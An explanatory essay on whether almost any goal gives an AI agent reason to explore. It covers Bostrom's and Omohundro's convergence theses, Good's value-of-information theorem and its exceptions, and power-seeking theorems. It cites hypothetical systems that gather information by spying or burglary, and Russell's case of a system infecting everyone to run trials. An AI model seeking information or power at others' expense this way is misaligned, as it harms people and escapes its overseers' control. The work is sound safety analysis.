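# Exploration and information gathering as convergent drives under model uncertainty

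## What does it mean to say that almost any goal rewards exploration?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, exploration means choosing an action at least partly for what it will reveal. An agent that does not know how its surroundings work can often serve its goal better by learning about them first, and this is true for goals that otherwise have nothing in common. Writers on AI safety therefore often describe information gathering as a convergent instrumental goal, meaning an intermediate goal that would help agents with a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. A theorem supports this claim, but there are a fair number of exceptions.

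Suppose a robot with ten minutes of battery left stands at a junction. One corridor leads to a workshop, where it could make one paperclip a minute, and the other leads to an empty room. The robot doesn't know which is which, and the door of whichever room it enters will lock behind it. Ignoring walking time, a robot that picks a corridor at random has an even chance of making ten paperclips or none, for an average of five. But a map on the wall takes one minute to read, and a robot that reads it first is sure to make nine.

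The same calculation applies to goals other than making paperclips. If the robot had to sharpen pencils in the workshop, at one a minute, the numbers would stay the same. A robot that had to dust the empty room, at one square metre a minute, would face the same choice with the corridors swapped. All of these robots do better by reading the map, as long as reading it takes less than five minutes. But the map is no use to a robot whose only goal is to stand at the junction and count aloud, because that robot would do the same thing wherever the workshop was.

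An *environment* (or world) is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any sequence of actions. The robot has two candidate environments, one with the workshop on the left and one with it on the right, and its *model uncertainty* is its uncertainty about which is the actual one. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it starts with, here a half for each environment, and its *posterior* is the set it has after taking its observations into account. If the map were right only nine times in ten, the posterior for the environment it showed would be 0.9, and reading it first would still bring 8.1 paperclips on average. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible history. "Go left" is one policy, and "read the map, then take the corridor it marks" is another. A *final goal* is one the agent has for its own sake, as this robot has paperclips.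 An *instrumental goal*, such as learning the workshop's location, is one the agent has because it helps achieve another goal.

### Bostrom's thesis

Most discussions of convergence start from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom first argued for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer can infer very little about an agent's aims from its intelligence, and needs some other way to predict what the agent will do. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to provide one. It holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for "a wide range ...", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

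Bostrom discusses five categories of such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. He covers information under cognitive enhancement, where he argues that better reasoning leads to better decisions and so makes an agent more likely to reach its goal. He adds that for similar reasons agents "will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

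The qualifier "many kinds" matters because some agents gain nothing from information. In a note, Bostrom gives the standard measure of a piece of information's value as the expected result of the best decisions made with it, minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. This value is never negative, but it is zero if the information will never affect a decision, as with the robot that counts aloud. Bostrom also warns that the measure rests on idealizations that often fail, including that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind.

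He then lists reasons why an agent might prefer to know less. Knowledge takes time to acquire and room to store. An agent with a reliable expert at hand may have little use for knowledge of its own. Some final goals involve being ignorant of certain facts, and an agent that has to make commitments to others or keep up an impression may be better off without some piece of knowledge. His example of an organism that cuts its losses is the sea squirt. The larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain, since a life on one rock calls for little information processing. (Academics, he remarks, sometimes observe the same thing in colleagues who get tenure.)

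In another of his examples, by contrast, an agent keeps gathering information after it has reached its final goal of making 32 paperclips. It could use spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, then test again in case the first tests were wrong. Each test adds less than the one before, but as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep testing and acquiring resources to test with. Even a very modest goal can therefore lead to endless information gathering. The agent differs from the sea squirt mainly because a brain takes a lot of energy to maintain for an animal that no longer needs it, whereas the agent gives up nothing by testing again, since it has nothing else to do.

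### Omohundro's drives

The underlying idea predates Bostrom's paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. He attributed this to "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom grants that the word "drive" is short and evocative, but he thinks it misleads because it suggests a psychological pull, something a person feels and may sometimes resist by willpower. People fill out their tax returns because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, and nobody would call this a tax-return drive. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the similar example of aeroplane passengers. They all have tickets because they wanted to get somewhere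 and expected a ticket to get them there, not because they have an urge to buy tickets. Similarly, an agent can gather information without having any part whose job is to make it do so, as long as it chooses the actions that best serve its goal.

Neither exploration nor knowledge of the outside world is among the drives named in the abstract of Omohundro's 2008 paper. The abstract lists drives to model and improve oneself, to have clear goals and behave in an economically rational way, to protect the system and its utility function (the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes), and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The closest of these is self-modelling, which Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation. A system that speeds up its own learning will perform better for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to modify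 itself. But a modification that subtly altered its goals would be a disaster by its present standards, so it also has a reason to understand itself in detail before making changes. Another paper by Omohundro (2007), on self-improving systems, also omits exploration and names four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described an "exploration drive" and derived it from the need for resources. A system that finds resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them, so it has a reason to search for them and to reach any new region first. Since most resources lie in space, he expected such systems to pursue space exploration.

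Omohundro's argument differs from Bostrom's and fails in different cases. Omohundro's agent explores to find matter and energy, so it has no reason to continue once more of them would not help. Bostrom's agent values information because it improves a choice, which can be true even when the information brings no extra resources. The map is useful to the robot at the junction, for example, even though it adds nothing to the robot's fixed battery. Bostrom's argument is more general, and it is the one made precise by the theory of the value of information.

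### Three claims that often run together

A sentence such as "almost any goal rewards exploration" can stand for any of these claims:

1. Information would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would therefore seek information.
3. They would seek it at the expense of others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) draws similar distinctions about power. He points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals (Goal Realization) to the claim that agents are likely to pursue it (Goal Pursuit), and he treats the two separately. He adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that agents would pursue some instrumental value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do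 not establish this third claim. Seeking information at others' expense, for example by reading a stranger's letters, is less extreme, but it raises the same difficulty, because showing that something is useful does not show how far an agent will go to get it.

The easiest claim to support is that information would help with many goals. It is about goals and situations rather than anyone's behaviour, and we can check it by arithmetic, as in the robot example.

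Whether agents would seek the information depends on what else they could do. Suppose a third corridor leads, in both environments, to a slightly worse workshop where the robot can make 9.5 paperclips in ten minutes. Reading the map still beats guessing between the first two corridors, by nine paperclips to five, but the best policy is now to ignore the map and take the third corridor. Arbital gives the example of a plane ticket to San Francisco. Paying $20,000 for one would get a traveller there, and would be more useful than doing nothing, but it isn't a good strategy when someone else sells the ticket for $400. To call a strategy convergent, one has to believe that the best policies for most goals include it. Arbital's semi-formal version requires this for 90 per cent of a large class of utility functions, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. Gathering some information is a broad enough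 strategy that it may well meet such a threshold, but reading this particular map is much less likely to.

An agent may also decline to pursue something that would serve one of its goals, because it usually has several goals and what serves one may damage another. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many things he cares about, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He also mentions, without developing the point, that inferring that artificial agents will pursue what is useful to them usually requires assuming that they have goals and optimize for them, roughly as an expected-utility maximizer would, which may not be true.

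The writers disagree mainly over the claim about harm to others. Omohundro expected rational systems to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors", and two of these four methods wrong somebody. He expected them because a simple goal gives no weight to anything outside it. A chess robot's utility function rewards won games and attaches no penalty to burglary, so if burglary wins games, the robot has a reason to burgle. Thorstad quotes a darker case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to every living person, since that is the quickest way to run medical trials. The system does this to get information about which compounds work.

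Thorstad doubts that capable systems would hold goals in such a crude form. He put the cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was far from the best available, and it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that such a model understands what people mean when they ask for a cure, but weak evidence about how it would act, because a model loses nothing by answering a hypothetical question, while an agent in the middle of a hard task might lose something by refusing.

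Omohundro defines his drives as tendencies that can be counteracted, and his remedy is to build systems with cooperative goals and surround them with laws and enforcement. So both men accept that an agent which gives enough weight to other people's interests will leave their secrets alone. They disagree about how likely developers are to end up with such agents, which doesn't depend on how useful information is.

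### Exploring for a goal and being curious

The agents discussed so far explore because it serves some other goal. An agent might also explore because finding things out is one of its goals, or because its designers reward it for doing so. For a long time, such an agent can look like one that explores to serve another goal.

Suppose the robot's designers give it one point for each paperclip and two points for each new notice it reads, and that ten notices hang on the wall, each of which takes a minute to read. The robot will now read notices until its battery runs out, collecting twenty points and making no paperclips. The convergence thesis is only about the original robot, which would have read the map and left because reading was a means to something else.

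Arbital applies the distinction to people. A pure paperclip maximizer would calculate the value of learning a given fact and pursue those it expected to lead to more paperclips. Humans have a separate urge to know. The entry attributes this urge to natural selection, which for a very long time acted on organisms that could not yet plan, and so gave them independent drives instead of such calculations.

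*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the objection that calculation is a poor substitute for curiosity because much useful information could not have looked useful beforehand. For example, a curious person might dig at an odd patch of ground for no reason and find treasure, though no estimate of benefits would have led anyone to dig there. The supplement answers that an agent could learn from past cases that idle investigation can turn up information that proves valuable for reasons nobody foresaw, and adopt a policy of looking for such information whenever doing so takes few resources. This policy would serve some of the same purposes as curiosity, without the agent taking any pleasure in investigating.

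That answer makes it plausible that an agent can explore well without valuing discovery for its own sake. It does much less to show which kind of agent a given training process will produce. The supplement leaves that question open and acknowledges that large language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did.

The two kinds of agent differ most clearly in when they stop exploring. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a superintelligence whose final goal is to eat tasty cheesecake, and which can find out how good a recipe is only by trying it. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources on new cheesecakes, never making the same one twice, until the expected improvement from one more recipe was negligible. Then it would keep making the best one it had found for the rest of time. An agent that valued novelty would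 find that unbearable, but the cheesecake eater would be making no mistake by the standard of its own goal.

Training can also make exploration a habit, without the system explicitly estimating what a piece of information is worth. A commenter on the forum post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes curiosity as a capability that learning systems pick up if it helps to increase their reward. The commenter adds that agents will not learn to explore in environments they can solve without exploring. How much a trained system explores would then depend on its training environment as well as its goal.

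## Why does a rational agent value information, and when does it not?

The idea that information helps with almost any goal rests on a theorem of decision theory, which philosophers call the value-of-information theorem, or Good's theorem. If an agent can learn something for free before making a choice, then by its own estimate it will do at least as well on average by learning first, whatever its goal is. It will do strictly better on average if what it learns might show that its original choice is no longer the best one. The theorem depends on several assumptions, and there are exceptions where they fail.

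### A test before a treatment

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give a patient a treatment. In world A the treatment works, which is worth 10, and in world B it does harm, which is worth −8. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both worlds, and the doctor thinks the two are equally likely. Without more information, her best choice is to treat, with an expected value of 1. If she could find out for certain which world she is in, she would treat only in world A and her expected value would be 5, so perfect information is worth 4 to her.

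Now suppose she can use a test that gives the right result 80 per cent of the time in each world. After a positive result, the probability of world A rises to 0.8, and treating has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4. After a negative result, the probability falls to 0.2 and treating would have an expected value of −4.4, so she does nothing. Half of all results are positive, so her expected value with the test is 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2.

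A test that is right only 52 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her. After a negative result, world A still has a probability of 0.48, and treating has an expected value of 0.64, which is better than doing nothing. She will treat the patient whatever the result, even though she learns a little from it about which world she is in. In this example, a test has to be right more than five times in nine, or about 56 per cent of the time, to be worth anything.

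| Test | What the doctor does | Expected value | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always treats | 1 | – |
| 52% accurate | Always treats | 1 | 0 |
| 80% accurate | Treats after a positive result | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | Treats after a positive result | 5 | 4 |

Even the 80 per cent test sometimes makes things worse. One time in ten, the patient is in world A and the result is negative, so the doctor withholds a treatment that would have worked and that she would have given without the test. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, therefore warns against thinking the theorem obvious. Accurate evidence can mislead, and the theorem shows only that the gains outweigh the losses when the agent weights both by its own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, the agent may not get the gain it expects.

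### The proof and its history

The proof is short. Write P(s) for the agent's probability that world s is the actual one, and u(a, s) for the utility of action a in that world. An agent that doesn't look has to pick one action for every case, so the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

An agent that looks will get some result e, move its probabilities to P(s | e), and pick the best action by those. Before looking, it can therefore expect

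Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s).

Multiplying P(e) by P(s | e) gives the probability that s is the actual world and e is the result. Let f(a, e) be the sum, over all worlds, of that joint probability times u(a, s). Then the agent's expected utility is maxₐ Σₑ f(a, e) if it acts without looking and Σₑ maxₐ f(a, e) if it looks first. Let a* be the action it would choose without looking. For each result e, the best action does at least as well as a*, so maxₐ f(a, e) ≥ f(a*, e). Summing over all results gives the theorem. The two sums are equal only if a* is still a best choice after every result that could occur.

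Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't give a lower total, because each state's income is at least as high as it would be under the national regime.

The theorem came out of a puzzle about probability. A card drawn face down from a full pack has a 3/13 probability of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). For someone who notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the probability is 1/5. Each probability is correct given the information it is based on, so it isn't clear why anyone should prefer to act on the second. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave this example in a 1931 paper and answered that a bettor with more information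 can expect to gain at least as much from a series of bets as one with less.

Few people noticed Hosiasson's result, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces how others reached it separately. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a two-page note that he never published, which Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Leonard Savage proved the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and I. J. Good's three-page paper of 1967 gave it the name most philosophers use. The Gestapo had murdered Hosiasson in Vilnius 25 years earlier.

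The proof makes several assumptions:

- **Conditioning.** After result e, the agent's probability for each world is the one it had previously given that world conditional on e.
- **Expected utility.** The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- **No cost.** Looking uses up no money, time or opportunities, and knowing the result doesn't make any outcome better or worse. Hearing who the murderer is before reading a detective novel fails this condition, since it spoils the book.
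- **No side effects.** Looking changes neither the world nor the actions available.
- **Distinct results.** Exactly one of the possible results will occur, and the agent can tell which one.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent doesn't know which decision it will face later, as long as it also treats the decision it ends up facing as evidence. For example, a stranger's offer of a bet on a horse may be a sign that the horse will lose. This extension matters for the convergence thesis because it means that an agent can have a reason to collect information before it has any particular use for it.

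### Comparing one test with another

An agent often has to choose between two sources of information. The statistician David Blackwell compared such sources in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where an experiment fixes the probability of each result in each possible world. Blackwell's theorem is that experiment X is at least as good as experiment Y for every decision-maker, whatever their prior, options and payoffs, exactly when someone could produce Y from X by adding noise. Adding noise means changing X's results at random, in a way that doesn't depend on which world is the actual one.

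For example, a lab could turn the 80 per cent test into a 70 per cent test by reversing one result in six at random. Anyone who has the better test can do the same by rolling a die, and then act as they would have with the worse one. So nobody should prefer the 70 per cent test at the same price.

The converse is harder to prove. Each experiment allows an agent's actions to vary with the world in certain patterns. An agent with a perfect weather forecast can carry an umbrella on exactly the days when it rains, but an agent with a 70 per cent forecast cannot. If Y is not a noisy version of X, Y allows some pattern that X does not, and some payoffs reward this pattern enough to make Y the better choice. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes this connection in terms of flexibility. One experiment is more informative than another exactly when it gives the agent more such patterns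 to choose from in any decision problem.

Many pairs of tests aren't related in this way. For example, a screening test might always be positive in world A and be positive half the time in world B. The doctor can expect 3.0 with this test and 3.2 with the 80 per cent test, so she prefers the 80 per cent test. But if the treatment's harm in world B were 2 instead of 8, she would treat even after a negative result on the 80 per cent test, so that test would have no value to her. The screening test would still raise her expected value from 4 to 4.5, because a negative result rules out world A. So agents with different goals may want quite different information, even though they will agree that less noise is better.

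### When learning leads to choices the agent would reject beforehand

The theorem requires that the choices an agent makes after looking be ones it would approve of beforehand. In some cases they aren't, because the agent will act on the beliefs it has by then. The proof therefore can't rest only on the agent's ability to ignore what it sees.

One such case needs infinitely many possible results, such as a machine that can show any positive whole number. In world B the machine tosses a coin until it lands heads and shows the number of tosses, so 1 has a probability of a half, 2 a quarter, and so on. In world A every number is equally likely, so each must have a probability of zero, although the machine is sure to show some number. Standard probability theory rules out world A's distribution through countable additivity, which requires the probability that any one of an infinite list of exclusive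 possibilities occurs to equal the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists, including the statistician Bruno de Finetti, have accepted this rule only for finite lists.

An agent whose prior breaks the rule might start by thinking the two worlds equally likely. After seeing any number, it will be certain of world B, because only in world B did that number have a positive probability. Offered a bet that wins 2 in world A and loses 1 in world B, it would accept now, with an expected gain of 0.5. But it knows that it would refuse after looking at the machine, so it would pay not to look. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld explored such failures in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). The simplest reply is to require countable additivity. Even without it, the theorem holds whenever the number of possible results is finite, as it is for any machine with a finite number of possible sensor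 readings, so the exception has little practical importance for artificial agents.

#### Imprecise probabilities

An agent may represent its uncertainty by a set of probability functions rather than a single one, for instance because its evidence doesn't favour one over another. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from, and the agent can bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

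Before learning which urn the coin toss selected, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half, and the bet has an expected value of 1. After learning it, the agent knows only that the probability is between 0 and 1, since that urn might hold any number of black marbles. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. Suppose the agent follows gamma-maximin, a rule that picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. It will then refuse the bet after learning the urn, because the bet's lowest expected value is now −1. So the agent expects 0 from learning and 1 from not learning, and would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning.

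Bradley and Steele explain the result by imagining the agent as a committee. One member believes that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another believes they are all in the second. Each would like to know which urn it is if they could then decide alone. But both foresee that the committee will be too cautious to bet once it knows.

They reply by adopting a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option does better under every probability function in the set. They prove that an agent with this rule is always permitted to take free information and is never required to refuse it. The rule sometimes permits the agent to pay to avoid information, and they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities avoids this. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring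 information, even when it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict. This exception could matter in practice, because a designer might well build an agent to guard against the worst case across several models of the world, and such an agent could avoid information that it would otherwise use.

#### Aversion to risk

The theorem can also fail for an agent that cares about the spread of its possible outcomes as well as their average. Many people seem to have preferences of this kind. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, someone with one of a hundred lottery tickets chooses between a sure £1 million and a gamble that pays £5 million on ten of the tickets, £1 million on 89 and nothing on one. Allais claimed that many people take the sure million, yet prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes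 both choices maximize expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that permits such preferences, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Ye applies it to an agent that squares the chances, so that an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. The agent has to choose between two lotteries:

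| | World 1 (chance 1/6) | World 2 (chance 1/3) | World 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

By the agent's standard, Lottery 1 is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28, and Lottery 2 is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so it prefers Lottery 1. Suppose it can first find out whether world 3 is the actual one. If world 3 is ruled out, Lottery 1 is worth about 1.11 and Lottery 2 about 1.22, so the agent switches to Lottery 2. If world 3 is actual, both lotteries pay nothing. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing Lottery 2, which the agent currently considers worse, so it prefers not to know. An agent that maximized ordinary expected utility would choose Lottery 2 with or without the information, so it would have no reason to avoid finding out.

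The usual objection to such preferences is that others can exploit an agent who has them. A bookmaker who knows the agent's preferences could threaten to tell it whether world 3 is actual and charge it a fee for staying quiet. Ahmed and Salow report several replies, including that such bookmakers don't exist and that sensible people would avoid them if they did, but leave the question open. For an artificial agent, the answer depends on its design. If its designers made it dislike variation in outcomes for its own sake, it might have reasons to avoid free information that don't apply to an ordinary maximizer.

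#### Inexact observation

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample needs no unusual prior or attitude to risk. An observer looks at an unmarked clock with a single hand and can judge the hand's position only roughly. Ye gives a smaller version with four equally likely positions, numbered 1 to 4 in a circle. A glance tells the observer that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it, so if it is at 1, the observer learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Before deciding whether to look, the observer hears of two bets. One wins 40 cents if the number is even and loses 60 cents if it is odd, and the other swaps even and odd.

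An observer who doesn't look will take neither bet. If the hand is at 1, a glance narrows the possibilities to two even positions and one odd one, so the observer will bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, because the neighbours of an odd number are even and the neighbours of an even number are odd. An observer who understands this beforehand will refuse to look, because they would be certain to lose 60 cents if they did.

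One objection is that an observer who learns "4, 1 or 2" could work out that the hand must be at 1, since no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow answer that the observer doesn't know exactly what the glance has taught them. They can act on what they have seen without being able to say what it was, much as a dog can follow a trail without knowing that it has any beliefs. Another objection is that a glance would make the middle position seem by far the most likely. If this effect is strong enough, it rescues the theorem, but Ahmed and Salow show that with suitable odds the problem remains as long as each neighbouring position keeps a probability above one quarter.

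The example depends on a disputed view of perception, and a machine can easily avoid the problem if it can store its sensor reading and work out in which worlds it would have got exactly that reading. But an agent that skips this step can make the same kind of mistake in everyday situations. Pettigrew describes a man with a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre, each equally likely. When asked, he answers "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A listener who takes either answer at face value will give teal a probability of one half, and will accept a bet that wins 3 on teal and loses 2 on the other colours. The bet has a negative expected value before the man answers, but the listener will accept it whichever answer he gives, so a listener who foresees this will prefer not to ask.

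The remedy is to condition on the fact that the man gave this answer. "Teal or ochre" then means ochre, and "rose or teal" leaves an even chance of teal, so the listener bets only when the odds are good. This could easily matter to an artificial agent that learns from people's reports, because the agent may misjudge when people would make a report, even if the report is true.

### Ye's repaired principle

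Odysseus wanted to hear the sirens' song but knew it would make him jump overboard, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Bradley and Steele use him as an example of someone who plans around his own future choices. His solution suggests how to repair the theorem, since he could safely listen once he could no longer act on what he heard.

Ye's principle is that an agent should prefer more evidence to less if the evidence is free and the agent is certain to follow the plan that it judged best before seeing the evidence. More evidence gives the agent more plans to choose from, and it can still plan to do the same thing whatever it learns, so its best plan can't get worse. For example, the risk-averse agent can look and then take Lottery 1 regardless of what it sees, and the agent with the urns can commit to betting on black whichever urn the coin picks.

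Ahmed and Salow defend a similar principle, which they call Conditionality. On their version, a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free, whether or not it ever learns the answer. In their example, someone programs a computer to bet on a coin toss according to what the coin is made of. The person may never find out what that is, but can still choose the best rule for the computer.

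Both principles avoid the trouble by having the agent choose before the evidence arrives. The agent must then stick to that choice, which can be difficult. After learning that world 3 isn't actual, the risk-averse agent will prefer Lottery 2, but it has to take Lottery 1 anyway. A simple program can fix its plan before it reads its sensors and then carry it out, but an agent that reconsiders its plans at every step, as a flexible agent normally would, may not be able to commit in this way.

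### Costs, mistakes and side effects

In practice, the most common reason not to gather information is its cost. Pettigrew recommends subtracting that cost from the information's expected benefit and comparing the result with the agent's other options. The doctor should therefore pay for the 80 per cent test only if it costs less than 2.2. If she could have spent the testing time on another patient, the comparison must also include what she could have achieved there.

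Analysing data also takes time. An agent that already has a lot of data may gain little from more, because it doesn't have time to work out what the data imply. It can't always solve this by first calculating whether the data are worth analysing, since that calculation also takes time, as would calculating whether to do it. At some point the agent has to rely on a rule it hasn't checked, such as stopping after a fixed time or when recent results have stopped changing its choice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is only about free information, but it affects every agent with limited time and computing power.

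A rational agent may also avoid information that it doubts it will use properly. Ye mentions this exception, which Sven Neth has defended, and sets it aside. Suppose the doctor is so tired that she expects to read the test backwards half the time and act on it anyway. The test would be no better than a coin toss, and she could expect only 0.5, compared with 1 if she treated without testing. Her best policy would be to skip the test or have a colleague read it. An artificial agent can be in a similar position when it reads text from strangers, some of whom may have written it to mislead the agent or change its behaviour.

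Looking may also have side effects, as when a cook opens the oven to check on a soufflé and makes it collapse. The agent can treat looking as an ordinary action and count its effects along with what it reveals, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that looking is worthwhile.

### When other agents react

Free information can also hurt an agent when others know the agent has it. For example, two farmers each expect a harvest worth 100, but they know that a flood will ruin one of their fields, with an even chance for each. If both dislike risk, they'll agree to share the surviving harvest equally. Each then gets 50, which is a utility of about 7.1 if utility is the square root of income. But if an accurate public forecast announces which field will flood before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Before such a forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or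 nothing, for an expected utility of only 5.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971. The proof fails here because it assumes the available options are fixed, but the forecast removes one of them by changing what the other farmer will accept. Ignoring the forecast doesn't help a farmer, so Ye's principle doesn't solve the problem. The standard reply is that the theorem still applies to information learned in secret, because an agent has the same options as before if no one else reacts.

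Even private information can be a disadvantage if others expect the agent to gather it. *The value of ignorance* analyses a contract in which one side can, before signing, privately learn about something that affects the payoffs. When there are two possible states of the world, the side that can learn benefits from having some chance of remaining uninformed. Even when additional information costs nothing, it never becomes perfectly informed in equilibrium.

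A good predictor can produce a similar result without any bargaining. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well things are likely to go given that the agent has taken it. An agent that follows this theory takes only the closed box, because agents who do so usually find the million.

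If an agent following evidential decision theory looks inside the closed box first, however, it will take both boxes, because the contents are then settled and taking both always brings $1,000 more. It expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so it will pay not to look. Pettigrew reports a theorem by Michael Nielsen that identifies, within a broad family of decision theories, exactly those that always value free information. Evidential decision theory isn't one of them. An agent following causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would bring about, takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it loses nothing by looking.

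These strategic exceptions could matter a good deal to artificial agents, which often deal with people and other software. Others may be able to read an agent's code, examine its records or run a copy to see what it will do. Bostrom's assumption that others can't see into the agent's mind may then fail completely. Before gathering information, such an agent has to consider how others will respond when they find out, and whether they have already acted because they expected it to look.

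## How widely is the incentive to explore shared across goals and environments?

The value-of-information theorem applies to one agent at a time. It shows that free information never lowers what the agent expects to achieve. This leaves open how many goals would benefit from a given piece of information and how much an agent would give up to get it. Both depend on which goals are possible and on what else the agent could do.

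### Two doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. One leads to outcome x and the other to outcome y, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two arrangements. Its goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, written u(x) and u(y). If the robot picks a door at random, its expected utility is the average of the two. If it first looks to see which door is which, it can choose the outcome it prefers, so looking is worth half the difference between the utilities, or |u(x) − u(y)|/2.

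Suppose the robot's goal is drawn at random, so that u(x) and u(y) are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A tie has zero probability, so the robot gains something from a free look under almost every goal. The two values differ by 1/3 on average, and looking raises the average result by half of that, from 1/2 to 2/3.

If looking reduces the robot's utility by c, it is worthwhile only when the two utilities differ by more than 2c, which is true for a share (1 − 2c)² of goals. (If each goal is a point in a square with sides of length 1, these goals fill two triangles in opposite corners, which fit together into a square with sides of length 1 − 2c.) That share is 81 per cent when c is 0.05 and 25 per cent when c is 0.25.

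If the robot also has a third door that it knows leads to outcome z, and u(z) is drawn in the same way, the average value of looking falls from 1/6 to 5/48, or from about 0.17 to 0.10. For a third of goals, z is the best outcome, so looking has no value.

| Cost of looking | Goals that gain, two unmarked doors | Goals that gain, with a third door known to lead to z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% |
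| 0.05 | 81% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% |

The incentive to look can depend as much on the environment as on the goal. With eight known doors beside the two unmarked ones, looking would not help with 80 per cent of goals, even if it carried no penalty. Adding unmarked doors instead makes looking more useful. If ten outcomes are shuffled behind ten unmarked doors, a robot that guesses still gets 1/2 on average, but a robot that looks gets the best of the ten outcomes, which averages 10/11. Looking therefore raises the average by about 0.41.

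### Power in a known environment

The best-known theorems about convergence concern power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They write V*(s) for the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s. As Thorstad presents it, their definition of power is

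Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for the current state and the average is over possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose a robot in a hallway must enter one of several rooms and then stay there permanently. Its best policy is to enter the room with the highest reward, so its power is the average value of that reward. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for one room, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten.

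Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer for most reward functions. Here, one state has more options than another if the futures reachable from it include a copy of every future reachable from the other, possibly with the states relabelled. "Most" means that if we take any probability distribution over reward functions and swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions favour the state with more options as favour the other.

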